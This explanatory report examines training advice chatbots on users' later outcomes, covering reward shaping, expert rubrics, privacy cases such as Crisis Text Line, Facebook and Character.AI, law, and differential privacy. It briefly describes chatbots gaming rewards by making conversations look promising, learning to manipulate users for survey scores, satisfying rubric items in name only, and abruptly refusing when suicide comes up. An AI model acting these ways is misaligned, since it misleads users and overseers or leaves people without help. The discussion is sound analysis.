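The angry draft loses credit even though the story ended well. The changes add up to 40, the final result minus the first prediction. The replies can't affect the first prediction, so a model that maximizes the total is still maximizing the real outcome. This is the appeal of potential-based shaping. It only divides up the credit, so someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

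The last row is essential because without the survey, the total reward depends on how favorable the prediction is when the conversation ends. The chatbot could raise that reward by making conversations look promising, much as the chatbot in the television experiment raised its customer's hopes.

The signal that requires the most follow-up data is a direct comparison of whole conversations, in which training favors those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. The company doesn't have to work out which reply caused the outcome, but it must wait for the outcome of every conversation it compares. It should compare only conversations that began in similar ways, because one about a forgotten birthday will usually end in less regret than one about a divorce, however good the advice was.

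Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-ups first to evaluate models, and training on them only after validation. They also propose separate scores for truthfulness, support and users' independence, with explicit limits on manipulation. They have not trained a model this way.

### Combining experts with outcomes

Counselors could choose which features of a reply to look for, as the studies of clinical prediction suggest, and follow-up results could set each feature's weight. Suppose the counselors write a 12-item rubric, with items such as whether the reply asks for the sister's side, and estimate how much each item helps or hurts. An AI grader could then check every reply in training against it.

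The company could test the items by randomly including or leaving out each one, independently of the others, wherever the counselors consider both versions safe. Every user then counts toward all 12 comparisons. Detecting an effect of 0.05 for each item would take about 12,560 answers, compared with about 150,000 in 12 separate experiments. This works best if an item's effect doesn't depend much on which others are present.

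The company doesn't have to choose between the counselors' estimate for an item, $w_e$, and the estimate from outcomes, $w_o$. It can weight each by its precision:

$$w = \frac{w_e/b^2 + w_o/v}{1/b^2 + 1/v}$$

Here $b$ is the counselors' typical error, and $v = 2/n$ is the squared sampling error of the survey estimate with $n$ users per group. As $n$ grows, the counselors' prediction counts for less. Suppose counselors expect an item to improve well-being by 0.10, with a typical error of 0.10, while the survey shows that it lowers well-being by 0.02. With 200 users per group, the two estimates count equally and the item gets a weight of +0.04. With 2,000 per group, the survey counts ten times as much as the prediction and the weight falls to about −0.01.

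A reward with 12 weights is much cruder than a large reward model, but it needs far less outcome data, and people can see why a reply scored well. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms generally prefer simple proxies because decision makers stop trusting a measure when nobody can explain why it moved. A counselor can also notice when the chatbot starts to satisfy a rubric item in name only, for example by asking for the sister's side and then ignoring the answer. But she can't notice a benefit that no item describes, so the company would have to keep looking for conversations whose results the rubric predicts badly and ask counselors what it missed.

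In another design, counselors or a trained grader reject dangerous replies, as in Luettgau's trial, and the company learns from follow-ups which of the acceptable ones help more. This uses expert judgment where it is probably most reliable. It fails if experts reject replies that would have helped, because the company then never collects the evidence that could change their minds.

Outcomes can also improve the expert panel if the company has counselors predict the result of each randomized comparison and then shows them what happened.

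Whichever design a company chooses, it needs some outcomes that it never trains on. It could keep a random group of users on an earlier version of the model for a year and compare their lives with those of users of the new one. This is slow and covers only a few versions, but Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

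## Privacy, consent and the choice of outcome

To learn whether reply A helped the brother, a company has to connect what he typed with how he and his sister are doing weeks later. A counselor who rates the reply needs only the transcript, which the company can strip of names. She can even work from invented messages, as the psychiatrists in Jafari's study did.

Training on outcomes requires an identifier that stays with the conversation until the follow-up arrives. The combined record of conversation and follow-up is more sensitive than either part alone, because it contains both what the brother wrote in anger and what happened to his family afterward. It also makes him easier to identify, since a relative might recognize the date of a quarrel or a hospital stay. The record also includes information about his sister, who was not asked for consent.

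### The case for linking chats to health records

Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users can write similar things while one is settled and the other highly agitated. Some of the patients at greatest risk say the least, while others whose thoughts are hard to follow may be no danger to anyone. An expert who sees only the text, however skilled, would have to give similar conversations similar scores.

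The group, most of them psychiatrists and researchers in London, therefore want to measure the person as well. After a short conversation, participants could report how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their beliefs, and how strongly they want to keep chatting. Researchers could also ask participants how they slept that night.

Clinicians would report episodes of severe harm that they suspect a chatbot contributed to, and invite the patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would link the transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes, compulsory treatment and self-harm. They would store names separately and analyze the data only in secure research environments with strict access controls.

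Health records include people who would never answer a survey, though they miss people who never seek care. Donated transcripts come only from patients who are well enough to consent and willing to share. Calculating a rate from reported episodes also requires knowing how many patients use chatbots, and how heavily. Fifty reports would be alarming if 1,000 patients were heavy users, and much less so if a million were. Morrin and colleagues want the data to supply those numbers, but they propose a research agenda and don't report results.

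One example from Morrin and colleagues suggests how outcomes could correct expert rules. Some chatbots abruptly refuse to continue when a user mentions suicide, which looks safe in a transcript. The researchers compare this to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Psychotherapy that ends early tends to have poorer results, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule does harm. They suggest supervised experiments to compare different ways of ending a conversation.

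### Crisis Text Line, Facebook and Character.AI

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message. Its board let the organization use old conversations to train new counselors without asking each texter. danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding board member, thought it would be unethical not to use them, because what counselors learn from one person's conversation can help the next person. The same reasoning is the best argument for training a chatbot on outcomes.

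The board then went further and allowed the organization's founder to start a for-profit company, Loris.ai, to sell communication training to businesses. It also gave Loris controlled access to conversations with identifying details removed. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. Within days, Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) announced that the organization was ending the data sharing and asking Loris to delete the data it had. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), boyd regrets voting for the plan.

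Critics objected mainly to the commercial use of the data, not to a leak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, had supported academic research on such data, but it argued that commercial research on crisis messages crosses an ethical line no matter how carefully identifying details are removed (EPIC, 2022). The terms of service permitted wider use, but as boyd writes, no one in crisis reads them. A chatbot company would do better to ask for permission when the user is calm, though it could not then include data from users who never return.

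Facebook's best-known experiment went wrong even though the researchers read nobody's posts. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 users. Software counted the positive and negative words in those users' own posts. Among users shown fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 standard deviations.

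After the results appeared in 2014, critics objected that users had agreed only to the standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics, according to Bit by Bit's *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*. The researchers had counted acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), defended the decision to publish but worried that Facebook might not have followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. The backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook, according to *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019).

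Facebook assigned users at random, as a company comparing a chatbot's replies should. People may dislike randomized comparisons whatever is being compared. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes the "A/B illusion", in which people object to a randomized test of two policies even though they would accept either one for everybody. This explains only part of the anger at Facebook, because the company had removed happy posts to see whether people's mood would drop. A company can better defend comparing two replies that counselors consider safe, especially if users can decline to take part.

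The dispute over Character.AI concerns what happens to a company's promises when the company fails. The service lets people talk to AI characters, including some presented as therapists. The company stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration". *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chatbot also assured users who asked that it would share nothing without their permission.

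Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to sell its platform. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the sale included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale. According to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026), they objected that the proposed deal would not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. The data included risk scores that the company had assigned to some users. These scores are predictions rather than outcomes, so a company that relies only on predictions can also build up a dangerous archive.

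According to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review any sale. On December 2, the company named a winning bidder, which offered more than $32 million. The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bidder would keep the service running and receive adults' chats, but not minors' accounts or data. The court scheduled its hearing for December 7 and 8.

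If Character.AI had also recorded how its users fared, the archive would have revealed more about them and probably been worth more. A company can reduce the privacy risk by deleting the link between chats and follow-ups once it has used them. If it kept only the weights of a 12-item rubric, a later owner would not receive any user's history.

### What the law requires

No major jurisdiction bans training on outcomes as such. The table shows the main rules that affect it.

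| Jurisdiction | Health data | Experiments on users | Reporting by chatbot companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the use of health data without a specific ground, such as explicit consent or regulated research | The AI Act bans manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents |
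| United States, federal | The health privacy law HIPAA covers clinics, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a chatbot that people use on their own | The Common Rule on consent and ethics review mainly covers federally funded research | No general duty to report harm to users |
| California | Consumers can limit how companies use sensitive data, including health data | No general consent rule for product tests | From July 2027, companion chatbot operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services |
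| Other states | Washington requires consent to collect health data that a service doesn't need | Maryland extends the Common Rule to all research on people in the state | Varies |

Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, so a user who agrees to chat hasn't agreed to a follow-up, and users can withdraw consent they have given. The AI Act bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that harmfully distort people's decisions, even if that wasn't the objective. A company whose model learned to manipulate users to get good survey scores might therefore violate the ban, though courts would have to decide whether a learned strategy counts as deliberate.

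American law relies more on a company's own promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that break them, as it did in 2023 against the online therapy company BetterHelp for sharing health information with advertisers. The date of a privacy policy matters in a bankruptcy because special limits apply if the policy in force when the company filed prohibited the transfer of personal information. Smalley reports that Character.AI updated its policy on July 1, while it was already looking for a buyer.

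Reusing old chats carries a particular legal risk. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI, alleging in part that it misled consumers by "retroactively repurposing user data" to train its model, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The suit also relies on a state privacy law that took effect in January 2026. A company that matched its existing transcripts with health records could face a similar claim.

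Verma noted that the Common Rule didn't bind Facebook because Facebook is a private company. The rule may apply when a university joins a company's study. Maryland's broader law applies to research, but people could disagree about whether an ordinary product test counts as research.

Reporting rules will not supply the missing outcome data. California's law requires a count of referrals to crisis services, but not a record of whether users called or how they were doing afterward. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, but its *AI Chatbots* (2026) still finds a lack of incident reporting and independent safety testing. It recommends that legislators require more transparency.

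### Privacy techniques and their cost

The simplest way to protect users is to give the company only averages. A separate organization could hold the follow-up answers and report the average result for each kind of reply. Those averages are enough to set the weights of a rubric, but the company can't use them to find out which users a reply suits. Averages can also reveal an individual's answer. If 41 of 100 users report a quarrel, and a second report that leaves out one user gives 40 of 99, anyone who knows who was left out can work out that this person reported a quarrel.

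Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each result. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results $S$, the analysis $M$ must satisfy

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. One person's answer can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and at most about 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$.

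The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the number of users. Suppose a well-being scale spans five standard deviations and the company adds the standard form of noise to each group's average. The squared error in comparing two groups then grows by a factor of $1 + 50/(n\varepsilon^2)$, where $n$ is the number of users per group.

| Users per group | Growth in squared error at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Growth in squared error at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
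|---|---|---|
| 392 | 1.13 times | 13.8 times |
| 6,280 | 1.01 times | 1.8 times |

Strong privacy therefore adds little error to a single large comparison, but every further result about the same people weakens the guarantee. To keep 12 comparisons within a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, the company would have to give each an $\varepsilon$ of 1/12, which would more than double the squared error even with 6,280 users per group.

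Differential privacy obscures rare harms most, because it limits what anyone can learn from a few people, and a rare harm shows up in only a few. Suppose one kind of reply leads to a crisis for 10 of 100,000 users and another kind does so for 20. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise added to each count would typically be about 14, enough to hide the difference.

The company can also have the user's phone randomize his answer before sending it. When he is asked whether he regrets following the advice, the phone could send his real answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer the rest of the time, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of 1. No one who saw the answer it sent could be sure of his real one, but the company could still estimate how common regret is. If about half of users feel regret, the company would need 4.7 times as many answers for the same precision, or about 29,000 per group instead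 of 6,280.

A phone can also compute a small update to a reward model and send only that. But most large chatbots run on the company's servers, so the company has the transcript anyway, and this method protects only the follow-up. Keeping transcripts on the phone as well would make errors harder to find. Meta's researchers, for example, could explain their assistant's needless goodbyes because they had the training replies.

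An opt-in panel avoids much of this by following only people who agree to it. A company with 100 million users could leave 99.9% of them out and still have a panel of 100,000. But volunteers may respond differently from everyone else. Suppose blunt disagreement raises well-being by 0.10 standard deviations among secure users and lowers it by 0.20 among fragile ones. If 40% of all users are fragile, the average effect is −0.02. If only 10% of the panel is fragile, the panel's average is +0.07, and the company will train its model to be blunter. Random assignment within the panel doesn't correct this.

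The company could count fragile members more heavily, so that they make up 40% of the weighted total. In this example, that would make a panel of 10,000 only about as informative as a representative one of 5,000. The company would also have to ask people how fragile they are, and assume that the fragile people who joined resemble those who didn't. A panel is still probably the best starting point, because it limits the data a company can lose or sell and its members know what they agreed to.

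### Who picks the outcome

Someone has to decide what the panel members will report. In this invented example, reply A makes the brother happier and gets him his money, but leaves his sister worse off.

| Outcome after three weeks (0 to 10) | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| His mood | 7 | 6 |
| His functioning, such as sleep and work | 6 | 6 |
| His stated goal, getting repaid | 8 | 6 |
| How his sister is doing | 3 | 7 |

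Reply B has the higher total only if the sister's score gets more than 20% of the weight, assuming the first three outcomes split the rest equally. More data would make the eight numbers more precise, but it wouldn't settle how much weight her score should get.

Mood is easy to measure and compare, but some good decisions make people unhappy for a while. Someone who leaves a violent partner may sleep badly and cry more for months. Functioning is less sensitive to a bad day, and clinicians already measure it. But if a questionnaire counts paid work as a sign of health, someone who quits a job to care for a dying parent will get a low score.

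Using people's stated goals leaves more of the choice to them. Some therapists use goal attainment scaling, in which the client agrees in advance which results would count as expected, better or worse, on a scale from −2 to +2. The brother might define 0 as a repayment plan and +2 as full repayment without a quarrel. A company could then average his score with that of someone who wants to run a marathon. But people can set goals that are too easy or cruel, and a model rewarded for the brother's success will help him even if his goal is to humiliate his sister.

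Effects on other people are the hardest to include, since those people aren't users and haven't consented. A company could ask the brother how his sister is doing, which is easy but unreliable, or ask her directly, which would reveal that he discussed her with a chatbot. The company may have to rely on experts instead. A counselor can at least judge whether a reply considers the sister's interests, without collecting any data about her.

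### The charge of paternalism

Suppose the brother asks for a firm message, and the model persuades him to call instead because earlier users who called were happier three weeks later. He may reasonably object that he asked for a draft, and that a company shouldn't decide how he gets on with his family. The objection is serious because the model talks to millions of people, most of whom won't know what it has learned to steer them toward.

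One reply is that every training signal steers people in some direction. Training on thumbs-ups steers them toward what feels good at the end of a conversation. Expert rubrics also contain values. An item that rewards asking for the sister's side makes sense only if understanding her is worth the effort, and it may not be for someone whose sister has abused him for years. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study disagreed about disclaimers partly because they had different ideas of good care. Using experts instead of outcomes therefore only changes who makes the value judgment.

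This reply shows that a company can't be neutral, but it doesn't follow that the company may choose for people without telling them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have defended steering people toward choices that are better by their own standards, as long as they remain free to choose otherwise. The economist Robert Sugden objects that people often have no settled preferences for a planner to discover. The brother may want to punish his sister tonight and to have her at his wedding next year, and a survey in three weeks would favor one wish over the other only because of when it was taken.

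A company can avoid some of the problem by giving users the evidence and leaving the decision to them. The model could mention that people who sent such messages late at night often regretted it, and then write the firm message. That would respect the brother's choice more than giving him a weak draft without telling him. The company would still have to decide what the model should do when the message threatens someone else.

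The optional well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues propose is a more direct answer to the charge, because users choose it. A company could also publish its follow-up questions and let users pick which outcomes matter to them. However, the people who would benefit most might never switch the mode on, and the default model would still need some other reward. The panel's bias would matter less in this mode if the people who choose it also answer the follow-ups, because the model would then learn from the same kind of people it serves.
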